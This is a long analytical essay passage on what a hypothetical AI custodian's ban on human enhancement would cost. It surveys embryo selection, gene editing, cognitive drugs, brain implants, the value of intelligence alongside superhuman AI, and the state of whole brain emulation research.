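The ban would stop people from raising human intelligence with genetic methods, drugs or brain implants. How much they would lose depends partly on how much these methods could achieve. Today's drugs do very little. Choosing among embryos might add a few IQ points, but going far beyond the present human range would take methods that nobody can use yet.

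### Choosing among embryos

Genes explain much of the difference in intelligence between people, but no common gene variant has a large effect. Thousands of variants each raise or lower intelligence by a tiny amount. To find them, researchers compare the DNA and test results of hundreds of thousands of people and estimate the effect of each variant. They can then calculate a polygenic score for anyone:

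score = *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + *b*₃*x*₃ + …

Each *x* is the number of copies of one variant the person carries (0, 1 or 2), and each *b* is the estimated effect of one copy. An embryo has nearly all the DNA variants it will have as an adult, so researchers can calculate its score too.

Couples who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) often have several embryos to choose from. A clinic can take a few cells from each, calculate the scores and transfer the embryo with the highest one. Compared with picking an embryo at random, the average gain is:

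expected gain in IQ = *i*(*n*) × 15 × √(*R*²/2)

Here *n* is the number of embryos, and *R*² is the share of the variation in IQ that the score predicts, from 0 for a useless score to 1 for a perfect one. The 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, which means that about two-thirds of people score within 15 points of the average of 100. The formula divides *R*² by two because embryos from the same parents have only half as much genetic variation among them as unrelated people do. The term *i*(*n*) is the expected highest value among *n* random draws from a bell curve, in standard deviations.

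For ten embryos, *i*(*n*) is about 1.54. If the score predicts 5% of the variation, the expected gain is 1.54 × 15 × √0.025, or about 3.7 points. If it predicts 50%, the gain is about 11.5 points. The table shows other cases.

| Number of embryos | *R*² = 0.05 | *R*² = 0.2 | *R*² = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 5.5 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 7.3 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 5.9 | 11.9 | 18.8 |
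| 1,000 | 7.7 | 15.4 | 24.3 |

Extra embryos soon stop helping much. Choosing from 100 embryos instead of 10 raises the gain by only about 60%, and very few couples could ever have 100. A better genetic score helps more, since one that predicts ten times as much of the variation in intelligence roughly triples the gain.

Bostrom and his colleague Carl Shulman made an early estimate of this kind in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014). They simulated ten million couples and found an average gain of 11.5 IQ points from choosing the best of ten embryos. They assumed that the predicted IQs of a couple's embryos would have a standard deviation of 7.5 points. The formula gives that figure when *R*² is 0.5, which is far above the *R*² of any published score.

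### Why real couples would gain less

Few couples have ten healthy embryos, and many embryos never lead to a birth. Suppose a couple has five, each with a 50% chance of becoming a baby, and the clinic transfers them from highest genetic score to lowest until one succeeds. With *R*² at 0.2, the expected gain is about 3.1 points, compared with 5.5 if the first transfer always worked. Gwern calculated in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* that choosing among ten embryos could add at most about 9 points if common variants explain a third of the variation in test scores. But using data from two groups of IVF patients and the much weaker genetic scores of 2016 and 2017, and allowing for failed transfers and miscarriages, Gwern estimated gains of only 0.39 and 0.68 points.

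Scores can also predict less well among siblings than among strangers. Children of educated parents may inherit variants associated with high test results and also grow up with more books and better schools, so a study of unrelated people will attribute some of the effect of upbringing to genes. That part of the score doesn't help a couple choose between embryos, because they would all grow up in the same home. The blog post *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains that companies therefore need to test whether, in pairs of siblings, the one with the higher score does better.

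Karavani, Zuk and colleagues estimated in *Screening human embryos for polygenic traits has limited utility* (2019) that screening with the technology of the time would add about 2.5 IQ points or 2.5 centimetres of height on average. They also tested the method for height, but not for IQ, on 28 large families with grown children. According to Science News' *Why screening DNA for 'designer babies' probably won't work*, the child with the highest genetic score for height was the tallest in only seven families, and was shorter than the family average in five. If the families had about ten children each, picking at random would have found the tallest child in about three of them. The score was therefore better than chance, but parents who relied on it would often have been disappointed.

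The same would be true of intelligence, even with a better score. Suppose the score has an *R*² of 0.2, a couple chooses the highest-scoring of ten embryos, and the IQs of siblings correlate at 0.5. The chosen child would have roughly a 30% chance of being less intelligent than a sibling born from a randomly chosen one of the other nine embryos.

### What companies claim

Herasight and a few other companies now sell polygenic scores for embryos, including scores for intelligence. The best published result for siblings comes from one of these companies. In 2026, its researchers reported a score that predicted 16.4% of the variation in performance on a reasoning test among people in a large British health database. No earlier published score had predicted more than 10%.

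They then compared 4,642 pairs of siblings. When one sibling's score was a standard deviation higher than the other's, that sibling did 0.355 standard deviations better on the test, compared with a difference of 0.406 between unrelated people. Most of the score's predictive power remained within families. Squaring 0.355 gives an effective *R*² of about 0.13, and the formula gives a gain of 5.8 points for the best of ten embryos.

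The researchers argued that the true effect is larger. The test had only 13 questions and took a few minutes, so results depended partly on luck, which is unrelated to genes. After correcting for this and adding data from 736 pairs of American children, they estimated the effect on underlying ability at about 0.45, which corresponds to an *R*² of 0.2 and a gain of 7.3 points. The correction makes sense because parents who choose an embryo care about the child's ability, not its luck on a short test. But it depends on an estimate of how unreliable the test was, so 7.3 is less certain than 5.8.

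Outsiders cannot fully check either number. All three of the journal's reviewers asked the company to disclose how it had built the score, but it refused for commercial reasons. Two reviewers accepted the refusal, and the third strongly recommended rejecting the paper. The researchers showed that a weaker score built from public data also kept most of its predictive power within families. That supports the general finding but does not confirm how well the company's own score works.

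A geneticist's blog post, *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, had earlier put the maximum gain from selecting among ten embryos at about 6 IQ points. The calculation assumed that common variants could predict at most 14% of the variation in IQ within families. This ceiling applies to ordinary test results, so the comparable figure from the company is 5.8 points, just below the ceiling, rather than 7.3. For comparison, when people take an IQ test twice, a month apart, their two scores typically differ by 8 points.

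The same blog post gives another reason for caution. In one large study, variants that seemed to raise a child's own intelligence tended to be associated with lower intelligence in the child when a parent carried them. This is more likely to come from a bias in the studies that nobody yet understands than from parents' genes really working against their children's, and the same bias could distort the scores.

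The scores also work less well for much of the world. Most of the data come from people of European ancestry, and among American children, the effect of the company's score was only 66% as large in African Americans and 59% as large in East Asian Americans as in those of European ancestry. The estimated gain of 7.3 points would therefore fall to about 4.8 and 4.3 points, though the East Asian figure comes from only 136 children.

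No one has yet measured whether adults selected this way as embryos are more intelligent than other people, because the first known child born after polygenic screening is not yet ten. *Foretelling the Future*, a 2025 review, notes that most of the evidence comes from models rather than births, and *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*, published in 2026, reports that professional societies do not think the method is ready for clinics. Shai Carmi, one of Karavani's co-authors, was more hopeful about the long run, saying in the Progress Educational Trust's *Genetic screening of embryos may not lead to smarter babies* that larger gains might be possible in 20 years or so, particularly for IQ. If the company's estimate is right, the possible gain has roughly tripled since Karavani's study.

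A gain of several IQ points would not make a child more intelligent than any previous human. Embryo selection can only produce a child that the same couple could have had by chance, so an AI custodian might not count it as enhancement. A strict custodian would forbid it anyway, because repeating it over several generations could produce descendants outside the present human range.

### Selecting over and over

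Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over the following 50 years, though they thought large effects could build up over several generations. If every couple chose the best of ten embryos and each generation gained 7.3 points, average IQ would rise by about 37 points in five generations, or about 150 years. This assumes that the score never becomes less accurate.

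Iterated embryo selection, which Shulman first described in 2009, could be much faster. EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* outlines the method. Scientists would score a group of embryos, turn stem cells from the best ones into eggs and sperm, combine these to make new embryos, and repeat the process. Nobody has to grow up between rounds, so many generations could fit into a small part of one childhood. Ten rounds of 7.3 IQ points each would add 73 points, or nearly five standard deviations. Fewer than one person in a million is now that far above average.

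This sum is too high. Each round of selection uses up some of the genetic variation that the next one needs, especially if all the embryos descend from a few people. Scores also rely partly on variants that have no effect themselves but lie near ones that do, and the reshuffling of DNA in each generation can separate the two. Researchers would have to keep updating the score, but they would have no adults from the new population to test it on.

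The main technical obstacle is making human eggs and sperm from stem cells. The 2014 study's abstract, quoted in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement, *New Paper*, describes rapid progress on such cells and predicts very large changes if the technique works in humans. A forecast on the EA Forum says the first baby from such cells will be born by 2033. Even a healthy baby would show only that one round of the technique can work. Errors in the chemical marks that switch genes on and off might build up over ten rounds, and doctors could discover the damage only after children were born.

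### Editing many genes at once

Selection depends on a good combination of genes arising by chance, whereas editing an embryo's DNA at hundreds of places could create one directly. In *Heritable polygenic editing*, Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues (2025) think it might become technically possible to edit tens or hundreds of variants at once in about 30 years, though they consider it highly uncertain whether anyone should.

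The study modelled diseases and their risk factors, not intelligence. It assumed that the known variants cause the diseases, then calculated the effect of editing the ten most important ones. These simulated edits cut the lifetime risk of Alzheimer's disease from 5% to under 0.6%, and of coronary artery disease from 6% to 0.1%. Simulated edits at five places in the genome lowered "bad" cholesterol by about five standard deviations, further than most people would vary naturally.

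Intelligence would probably be harder to change than cholesterol, which responds so strongly because a few rare variants have large protective effects and almost everyone lacks them. Depression may be a better comparison. In the same model, ten edits lowered its lifetime risk only from 15% to 9%. Visscher and colleagues note that a typical variant changes a trait by less than about 1% of a standard deviation, which for IQ is 0.15 points. Even at that upper limit, adding 15 points would take 100 changes, though a thousand could in theory add 150.

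Editing also requires more knowledge than selection. A variant can predict higher intelligence without causing it, because people tend to inherit it with a neighbouring variant that does. Parents who select an embryo with the first variant will usually get the second too, but editing only the first won't raise intelligence, and may do harm if that variant affects something else. Researchers have so far confidently identified few of the variants that cause common diseases, though Visscher's team expects them to find many more in the next few decades.

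Editing tools sometimes cut DNA in the wrong place, and each extra edit adds to the risk. An error in an embryo can also pass to that person's descendants, unlike an error in an adult's liver or blood.

### Why large gains might not add up

Most genes affect several traits, so changing one to raise intelligence may change something else. According to AFHU, a group that raises money for the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, the variants linked to high IQ are also somewhat linked to anorexia. The company that reported the 2026 score looked for such side effects among 20 psychological traits in American children and found mostly beneficial ones, including fewer symptoms of attention disorders. But those children were nine or ten, and anorexia usually begins later.

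A side effect that is harmless in the normal range might also become serious outside it. A variant that slightly raises the risk of an illness does little damage on its own, but if scientists changed a thousand variants and many of them raised the same risk, the increases could add up just as the benefits did. Visscher and colleagues warn that an embryo edited for a very large change in one trait might not survive.

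The benefits might also stop adding up. Suppose two variants each make a certain type of brain cell grow faster. Either might be useful by itself, but both together might make the cells grow too fast. Polygenic scores add up the effects of single variants, so they would not account for this. Studies of human DNA and breeding experiments with animals suggest that most effects do add up. This is good evidence for moderate gains but weaker evidence for extreme ones, because some harmful combinations may be so rare that nobody has been born with them.

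IQ becomes hard to interpret at that level. The tests rank people against each other, and in a population of eight billion the highest score would be about 195. It is therefore unclear what someone could do if editing raised their IQ to 250. They might think far better than anyone who has ever lived, or they might solve familiar puzzles quickly and otherwise not be very different from other people.

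The case for gains of one or two standard deviations is much stronger. People that intelligent already exist and are mostly healthy, so human bodies can support such minds. A ban that stopped other people's children from reaching that level would do harm even if larger gains proved impossible.

It is less clear who would be worse off without these methods. Embryo selection doesn't make any child cleverer, because it causes a different child to be born. On the person-affecting view, forbidding it deprives the parents of a choice but harms none of the children. On the total view, the loss counts if the cleverer children would have had better lives or improved other people's. Editing is more like a treatment, because the edited embryo could be the same individual who later benefits, although very extensive editing might change who that individual is. Neither method raises the intelligence of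 people already born. Doctors can edit some cells in adults, but Visscher's team doubts whether that will work for traits that depend on many genes in tissue as hard to reach as the brain.

### Drugs

People who are already alive could take drugs to try to improve their thinking. The three that healthy people most often use for this are methylphenidate (Ritalin), dextroamphetamine and modafinil. Doctors prescribe the first two for attention disorders and modafinil for narcolepsy.

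*How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) combined 47 experiments in which healthy adults who were not short of sleep took methylphenidate, modafinil, dextroamphetamine or a placebo before doing mental tasks. Methylphenidate improved performance by 0.21 standard deviations overall and modafinil by 0.12, while dextroamphetamine had no significant effect. By convention, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations is small, 0.5 is moderate and 0.8 is large.

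| Drug | Overall effect | Largest significant effects on particular abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Methylphenidate | 0.21 | Recall 0.43, sustained attention 0.42, resisting impulses 0.27 |
| Modafinil | 0.12 | Updating information held in memory 0.28 |
| Dextroamphetamine | None found | None found |

If IQ rose as much as scores on the average task did, methylphenidate would add about 3 points and modafinil about 2. But the tasks were separate tests of memory and attention, and someone can do better on them without becoming generally more intelligent. Most experiments tested people within a few hours of a single dose, so they do not show the effects of taking the drugs for years. The averages also leave out more than 20 studies because the necessary data could not be obtained, and including them might have changed the results.

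Work and study usually require more complicated thinking than these tasks do. In *Not so smart?*, Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023) tested the drugs on the knapsack problem, in which people choose from objects of different weights and values to pack the most valuable load within a weight limit. Taking the objects with the most value per kilogram often fails, because they may leave unused capacity when another combination would fit more value within the limit.

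Forty adults each took the three drugs and a placebo, one per session, with sessions at least a week apart. In each session they tried eight knapsack problems twice, with up to four minutes per attempt. They found the best answer about half the time, and the drugs did not significantly change that. But on average, the items they chose were worth slightly less on the drugs than on the placebo.

The volunteers worked harder for these slightly worse results. On methylphenidate, they spent almost as long on the easiest problems as they did on the hardest ones with the placebo. Methylphenidate and dextroamphetamine also made them move objects in and out of the knapsack more often, but each move added less value, and their first attempts to fill the knapsack were closer to random. People whose moves were better than average on the placebo tended to fall below average on the drugs, while those who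 were below average on the placebo tended to improve.

Bowman's team concluded that the drugs increase motivation but make people less systematic. The study tested only forty people on one type of puzzle, which is not enough to show that the drugs generally make clever people think less well. But the result fits other evidence that the drugs work partly by changing how people feel about a task. *The Dark Side of "Smart Drugs"*, a 2025 review, describes research in which methylphenidate made students more interested in dull mathematical exercises. Greater interest could help someone finish a tedious task, such as a tax return, even if the drug did not improve their ability to understand it.

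Earlier research raised similar doubts. One team compared the amphetamine drug Adderall with a placebo on many measures of memory, creativity and other abilities, and found no effect on any of them. The same researchers mention that trial in *Enhancement stimulants*, a later paper on the benefits users perceive. People may keep taking such drugs because they feel sharper, whether or not their thinking improves.

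Embryo selection looks more promising than these drugs. Its estimated gain of 6 or 7 points with ten embryos is at least twice what methylphenidate might add, and it would last a lifetime instead of an afternoon. Gene editing might eventually do far more than either. But adults can try drugs, notice the side effects and stop, an advantage that matters for anyone living under the ban.

The weak effects of today's drugs are also poor evidence of what future drugs could do. Companies developed today's drugs to treat illnesses, not to improve reasoning in healthy people. Scientists who understood much more about how brains learn might find drugs that do this, or they might find that healthy brains leave little room for improvement. A custodian that permanently stopped the research would keep people from finding out which.

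### Brain stimulation and implants

Electrical devices have given mixed results so far. *The Downsides of Cognitive Enhancement* describes an experiment in which researchers passed weak currents through the skulls of volunteers who were learning to work with numbers. Stimulating one area helped people learn but made it harder for them to automatically apply what they had learned. Stimulating another area had the opposite effect. Such trade-offs may be due to crude methods, since a current through the skull affects a wide region of the brain.

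Electrodes inside the brain can be far more precise. Surgeons have given paralysed people implants that let them move a cursor or produce words by thinking. These implants restore abilities that most people have, so they are treatments and the ban would allow them. Making a healthy person more intelligent is harder, because the implant would have to improve reasoning, which scientists barely understand, rather than just recognise signals the brain already produces. Healthy people also have more to lose from brain surgery, and a phone already gives them most of what a simple link to a computer would.

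## What is higher human intelligence worth when an AI already does the thinking?

A medical researcher who took a treatment that made her far more intelligent might discover a cure that saves other people, or win a post that would otherwise have gone to a colleague. Her own life might go better because she made fewer mistakes and enjoyed more of what she read and heard. She might also understand things that had always baffled her, which many people want for its own sake. A custodian AI that outthinks every human would make some of these benefits almost worthless and leave others as valuable as before, so the loss from the ban includes only the benefits that would still have been worth having.

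### Discoveries that help other people

Many people defend cognitive enhancement by pointing to what enhanced scientists could do for everyone else. Nicholas Agar answers them in *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), using the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's distinction between external and internal goods. As Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Objective and Anthropocentric Ideals of Enhancement* (2014) explains, prize money is an external good of chess because winning brings it in, while planning an endgame well is an internal good because you have it only in playing. A cure for cancer is likewise an external good of medical research.

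Agar thinks external tools are a better way to get external goods than altered brains. *Should we bet on radical enhancement?* (Danaher 2014) describes Agar's example of a Pharaoh who wants a pyramid. The Pharaoh could pay for drugs and robotic limbs to make his workers stronger, or for machines that cut and haul the stone. Agar would choose the machines. An implant has to work with living tissue, and engineers still struggle to connect electrodes to neurons, while a separate machine only needs controls that people can use.

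Danaher drew the choice as a decision tree, and a short formula can express much the same reasoning. Let *E* be the value of cures and other practical results. Let *p*ᵣ be the chance of getting them with radical enhancement and *p*ₘ the chance without it. Let *I* be the value of the internal goods people have now, and *N* the value of whatever would replace them. Radical enhancement is the better choice only if

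*N* − *I* > (*p*ₘ − *p*ᵣ) × *E*

Danaher left *N* out of his tree, on the grounds that nobody yet knows what the new internal goods would be. If a custodian does all the research, cures arrive just as fast whether or not people enhance themselves. The two probabilities are then equal, so *E* drops out and enhancement is worth having only if the new internal goods are better than the old ones.

But unlike a Pharaoh's machines, a custodian AI has no owner, so it could enforce the ban on biological modification without sharing its discoveries. Human scientists would then still be the only source of new cures, and their intelligence would matter to other people as much as it does today.

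Danaher also discusses an objection based on the philosopher Andy Clark's view that calculators and encyclopedias are parts of the minds of the people who use them. If Clark is right, Agar may have no good reason to treat a tool differently from an implant. Agar replies that the boundary between a person and the outside world still matters for some purposes. His reply is even stronger when applied to a custodian, because a custodian, unlike a calculator, can refuse a request.

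### Getting ahead of other people

*Human Genetic Enhancements* (Bostrom, 2003) compares height with health. Tall men in Western societies tend to earn more and have more influence, so parents might sensibly pay for genes that add two inches to a son's height. If all parents did so, they would all have spent the money and nobody would be better off. Economists call height in this sense a positional good, because it helps you only by putting you ahead of others. Health is different, because becoming healthier makes no one else worse off and may protect others from infection.

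Bostrom thought intelligence was valuable partly for its own sake and partly as an advantage over other people. Most people would like to be a bit smarter even if it didn't improve their standing. Others might benefit too, from better conversation and the extra taxes a smarter person pays. But when a smarter applicant gets a job, another applicant loses it.

A small example shows how the competitive part can make everyone worse off. Two equally able people want a post worth 10 to either of them. A treatment costs 2 and guarantees victory over an untreated rival. If neither takes it, each has an even chance of the post, and that chance is worth 5. If only one takes it, she ends up with 8 and her rival with nothing. If both take it, their chances are even again, but each has paid 2, so each gets 3 on average. Each does better by taking the treatment whatever the other does, so both take it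 and average 3, when a ban would have let them average 5.

Sparrow (2015), in *Enhancement and Obsolescence*, worries that if enhancement treatments keep improving, each generation of enhanced people might lose out to the next, and someone might be obsolete by their early twenties. He calls this an "enhanced rat race" and thinks it may be rational to prefer a world without many of these enhancements.

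If an AI supplied everything, fewer people would need to compete for jobs, but other contests would continue. In *The path to utopia*, a 2024 Clearer Thinking interview, Bostrom pointed out that two billionaires who each want the world's biggest yacht can't both have it, however rich the world becomes. The same is true of first prizes. In contests like these, one person's gain is another's loss, so humanity as a whole loses nothing when the ban stops people from improving their chances. But the ban also means that the same people keep coming last. If enhancement were allowed, a society could offer it first to those who learn most slowly.

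### A better life of one's own

Children who do well on intelligence tests tend to be healthier as adults and live longer. Within a country, intelligence is much less closely linked to how satisfied people say they are with their lives.

These patterns don't show what would happen to someone whose intelligence rose. Poverty or illness in childhood can lower both test scores and later health. Intelligence also helps people get qualifications, money and safe jobs, which all protect health. Researchers can try to separate these effects by comparing people with the same adult income, but that may hide a real benefit of intelligence, since it helped some of them earn that income. If researchers ignore income, they may credit intelligence with the effects of having rich parents.

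Under a generous AI custodian, much of the health advantage of higher intelligence would probably disappear, whatever its cause. Nobody would have to take a dangerous job or go without a doctor, and the AI could remind everyone to take their pills. Intelligence is also only weakly connected with life satisfaction, which suggests that a modest rise in intelligence would not make most people much happier. But people may expect more from life as their abilities grow, and then their answers would not show a real improvement. Nor can any study include people far beyond the present human range.

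Bostrom also suggested in his 2003 paper that a better mind is worth wanting because it might help people work out what to do next. An AI custodian could tell a woman how to get almost anything she wanted. It could also advise her on whether to have a child or leave her religion, but she might reasonably want to decide these things herself, and decide well. A better mind would still have this benefit under custody, though very intelligent people make bad choices too.

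### What is there to do once machines do it better?

Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* (2024) is about a world in which superintelligent AI has arrived safely. On his page about the book, Bostrom calls this world "post-instrumental", meaning that nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. According to Hammerton's 2024 review, Bostrom thinks losing paid work is a shallower problem than no longer needing to make an effort even for one's own benefit. For example, tiny robots could exercise people's muscles while they slept, and an AI could write new knowledge straight into their brains.

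The ban would prevent some of this. A custodian that refused to enhance people would probably refuse to write knowledge into their brains, so anyone who wanted to speak Greek would still have to learn it. In Bi's *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (2025), Bostrom said that to write knowledge into a brain, an AI would have to read perhaps trillions of connections between brain cells, work out what they encode, and change them without damaging what was already there. Until an AI can do that, he said, the best methods are the traditional ones, such as reading, thinking and talking. Under the ban they would always be the best methods, so people would keep a practical reason to study that they might lose in the open future.

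People can also give themselves things to do by adopting goals that come with rules, which Bostrom calls artificial purpose. His example in the *Clearer Thinking* interview is golf, where you could carry the ball to each hole but your aim is to get it there with a club. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of *Deep Utopia* points out that people still climb Everest although they could hire a helicopter. The reviewer is less sure that sport would survive, because if people had engineered or robotic bodies, whoever had the best body would win. Keeping competition fair might take a surveillance state that restricted technology. A custodian enforcing the ban would be something like that state, so traditional sport would probably be safer under the ban than in the open future.

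In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which could evaluate 200 million chess positions a second, beat Garry Kasparov, perhaps the best human player ever, but people went on playing chess and watching one another play. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Veridical Engagement and Radical Enhancement* (2014) sets out Agar's explanation, which is that spectators enjoy a feat when they can imagine, more or less accurately, what it is like to perform it. No spectator can imagine thinking like Deep Blue, but an ordinary player can read Kasparov's notes on a game and follow his thinking, because Kasparov was once a beginner too.

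Agar uses the same idea against radical enhancement. People admired Haile Gebrselassie when he ran a marathon in 2:03:59 in 2008. Runners with artificial blood cells might need a 262-mile race to challenge them, and Agar thinks people today would care less about it. This is one reason he thinks the benefits of enhancement eventually decline, so that an extra 100 IQ points might make your life better while an extra 500 might make it worse. McBain (2014), in his review of Agar's *Truly Human Enhancement*, complains that Agar doesn't make clear where moderate enhancement ends.

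*Philosophical Disquisitions* objects that Agar's account of what people find interesting doesn't settle what would be good for them. Its author could also imagine the longer race quite easily, by combining the experiences of sprinting and long-distance running. Agar himself allows that enhanced people might find their new abilities thrilling. His argument may explain why people today don't long for those abilities, but it is weak evidence that having them would make people worse off.

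A review of *Truly Human Enhancement* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* discusses a more troubling case, in which a chess player has a chip with Deep Blue's powers put into her brain. Agar thinks she would miss the valuable experience of gradually developing her own talent. The reviewer replies, much as Bostrom did, that enhanced people could find harder challenges.

People stayed absorbed in chess after computers surpassed them, without becoming any cleverer, which is reassuring about life under the ban. But chess players mostly play for the sake of the game, and nobody relied on their moves. If an AI can cure patients that human doctors can't, most patients will want the AI. A doctor who loved medicine because patients needed her would lose what she valued most, even if she could still practise it as a hobby. Enhancement would not make patients need her again unless it made her better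 than the custodian.

### Being told the answer and understanding it

Transhumanists can reply to Agar that a machine can't give you some intellectual goods, because the good lies in understanding the truth yourself. For example, a custodian can tell you that a theorem is true without your seeing why. In the *Clearer Thinking* interview, Bostrom listed understanding truths among the things people in his utopia could enjoy, alongside contemplating beauty and admiring goodness. *Astral Codex Ten* adds that they could do this after others had made all the discoveries, much as people today enjoy a proof somebody else found.

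Even a very patient AI teacher could not teach people more than their brains can hold. If a proof had 50,000 steps, the AI could explain each one until you were sure of it, and you would end up certain of the conclusion. But you might never see how the whole proof fits together, because you would have forgotten most of the early steps before you reached the last. A better memory might let you understand the proof as a whole.

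In *Weak transhumanism*, Brennan (2023) reports Agar's worry that radically enhanced scientists would produce theories that unenhanced scientists couldn't follow. The unenhanced would have to accept these theories on authority, which they would find deeply dissatisfying. An AI custodian that outthinks everyone would put all human scientists in that position. Agar's worry is therefore a reason to reject enhancement only if unenhanced scientists could otherwise follow the science. If an AI's theories are already beyond them, enhancement might be the only way for them to catch up.

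Like Blackford, Brennan recommends reaching radical enhancement through moderate steps, but he would spread them over many generations and make some of the changes before birth or in early childhood. If he is right, a ban on moderate enhancement would also remove the safest way to understand what the AI knows.

If the custodian shared its discoveries, people living under the ban could learn from it for ninety years and still not get to most of what they were able to understand. Bostrom told Bi that people with very long lives might want to save some mysteries for later. The ban would therefore limit the depth of people's understanding much more than its breadth. That would be a serious loss to someone who has spent her life trying to see why a theorem is true, but a slight one to someone who cares mainly about his garden and his grandchildren.

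Understanding may also affect whether a life has meaning. Hammerton explains that, on Thaddeus Metz's theory, a meaningful life has to produce something of value, and people whose efforts are redundant could not do that. More intelligence would not help unless it let them do something the AI couldn't. Bostrom suggests that loving and appreciating what is good might be enough. If so, a mind that could appreciate more might have a more meaningful life, even if it contributed nothing.

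### How much of the case is left?

The usual argument for cognitive enhancement depends heavily on cures, inventions and careers, and an AI custodian that shared its knowledge would remove most of that argument. The ban would not be wholly to blame, because human scientists would be just as unnecessary without it if AIs were far more capable than any human. People under the ban would mainly lose what they could have understood, enjoyed and decided for themselves.

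That loss is probably small for most people if the gains they miss are within the present human range. The cleverest people alive don't seem to have far better lives than everyone else, and a good AI teacher could give ordinary people much of what the cleverest understand. But the custodian's superior intelligence doesn't make gains far beyond the human range less valuable to the person who has them. It may make them more valuable, because there would be so much more to understand. Nobody knows how good that understanding would be, but anyone who expects it to be among the best things in a posthuman life should count the ban on cognitive enhancement as a great loss, even if the custodian has cured every disease.

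## Would an uploaded person survive, and what does barring uploading cost?

Uploading would change people more than any drug or edited gene. A person who ran on a computer would have no body to grow old, could keep backup copies and could redesign her own mind. Bostrom's estimate of 10^54 life-years assumed that most future minds would run on computers. Philosophers disagree about whether uploads would be conscious, and if they aren't, nobody would live those years. They also disagree about whether an upload would be the same person as the original, which matters to anyone who uploads to escape death.

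### How to copy a brain

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes what it would take to copy a particular person's brain into a computer. Technicians would preserve the brain with chemicals that hold its fine structure in place, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph every slice through a microscope. Software would line up the pictures, trace each nerve fibre from one slice to the next, and identify the type of each nerve cell (neuron) and its synapses, the junctions where it meets other neurons. A computer would then use this information, and rules for how neurons affect one another, to calculate the brain's activity from moment to moment. The emulation would also need a simulated body or a robot, and something to see and hear.

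The experts they consulted thought the pictures would need to show details 5 nanometres across, in slices 50 nanometres thick. (A nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre.) At that resolution, a 1.4-litre human brain contains about 10^21 points. Storing one byte for each would fill about a billion one-terabyte drives.

This method destroys the brain, and Sandberg and Bostrom thought that scanning a living one would be much harder. On the other hand, nobody would need to understand how the whole brain thinks, just as someone can copy out a book in a language they can't read. They would need to know how each kind of part behaves, and how much detail to include. The roadmap lists eleven possible levels of detail, from broad functions down to quantum physics. These are some of them:

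| Level | What the model includes |
|---|---|
| 2 | Which regions of the brain connect to which |
| 4 | Individual neurons, when they fire and the changing state of their synapses |
| 5 | Also the voltages and electric currents in each cell |
| 6 | Also the concentrations of the chemicals that cells use |
| 7 | Also proteins and the activity of genes |
| 10 | The positions of single molecules |

Most of the experts seemed to think a model between levels 4 and 6 would be enough. Two were more optimistic about simpler models, and two suspected that the first emulations would need some features from levels 8 and 9.

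The plan works only if there is some level below which the details stop mattering. Computers have such a level, so an engineer can predict what a program will do from its ones and zeros, without tracking the current in every wire. Turbulent water doesn't, because tiny eddies can grow until they change the whole flow. If the brain is like turbulent water in this respect, emulating one is infeasible. Sandberg and Bostrom thought researchers could find out whether it is by emulating small pieces of brain and comparing the emulations with the originals.

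### Has anyone uploaded a fly?

Scientists mapped all 302 neurons of a worm, *C. elegans*, in the 1980s. In 2024 they finished mapping an adult female fruit fly's brain, which has 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses, according to *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026) in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука. *别笑，你的游戏水平真不如一只数字果蝇* (2026), on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, reports that the Janelia research campus, Google and others released a map of a male fly's whole central nervous system on 3 September 2026. The map covers over 166,000 neurons and includes the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so researchers can follow signals from the senses to the neurons that control movement. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly half a million times as many as the male fly's central nervous system.

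A wiring map of this kind, called a connectome, records which neurons connect and how many times, but not how strong each signal is, how a synapse changes when the animal learns, or what happens when a chemical such as octopamine spreads through the brain. Researchers at Berkeley filled some of these gaps with simple assumptions. In their model of the female fly's brain, every neuron adds up the signals it receives, fires when the total reaches a threshold shared by all neurons, and then starts again. When they switched on the neurons that taste sugar, activity reached the neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts, as it does in a real fly. They also tested the model on live flies, and Троицкий вариант — Наука reports that some of the predictions were right and some wrong.

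In March 2026, the start-up Eon Systems used this model to control a simulated fly body that walked, cleaned its head and ate. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026), its chief executive, Michael Andregg, claimed "91% behavior accuracy". Outside scientists were unconvinced. The neuroscientist Shahab Bakhtiari, quoted in Phonandroid's *Le cerveau d'une mouche a-t-il vraiment été transféré dans un ordinateur ?* (2026), found the company's blog post insufficient to support its claims. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* questions how the model could control a body when it seemed to have no spinal cord.

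Two weeks after Eon's announcement, another team showed that a network based on a worm's connectome could also control a digital fly, as The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* reported. The team had trained the network until the fly moved convincingly. A reviewer of the team's paper, *The digital sphinx*, called Eon's talk of uploading deceptive. If a network based on a worm's wiring can make a digital fly move convincingly, such movement is poor evidence that a program works like a fly's brain.

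In September, hobbyists connected the male fly's connectome to computer games, which led to another round of claims about uploading. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) found that most of the programs he could check did not model the full path from sensation to movement. The one that played the rhythm game Beat Saber was trained on a single song and made little use of visual input. He concluded that nobody has uploaded a fly.

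All healthy flies walk, clean themselves and eat, so a program that does these things may have captured nothing about the particular fly it came from. Memory would be a better test. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested training an animal before scanning its brain, then checking whether the emulation remembered what the animal had learned. Carboncopies' *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community* calls for researchers to agree on careful definitions and ways of checking claims about emulation.

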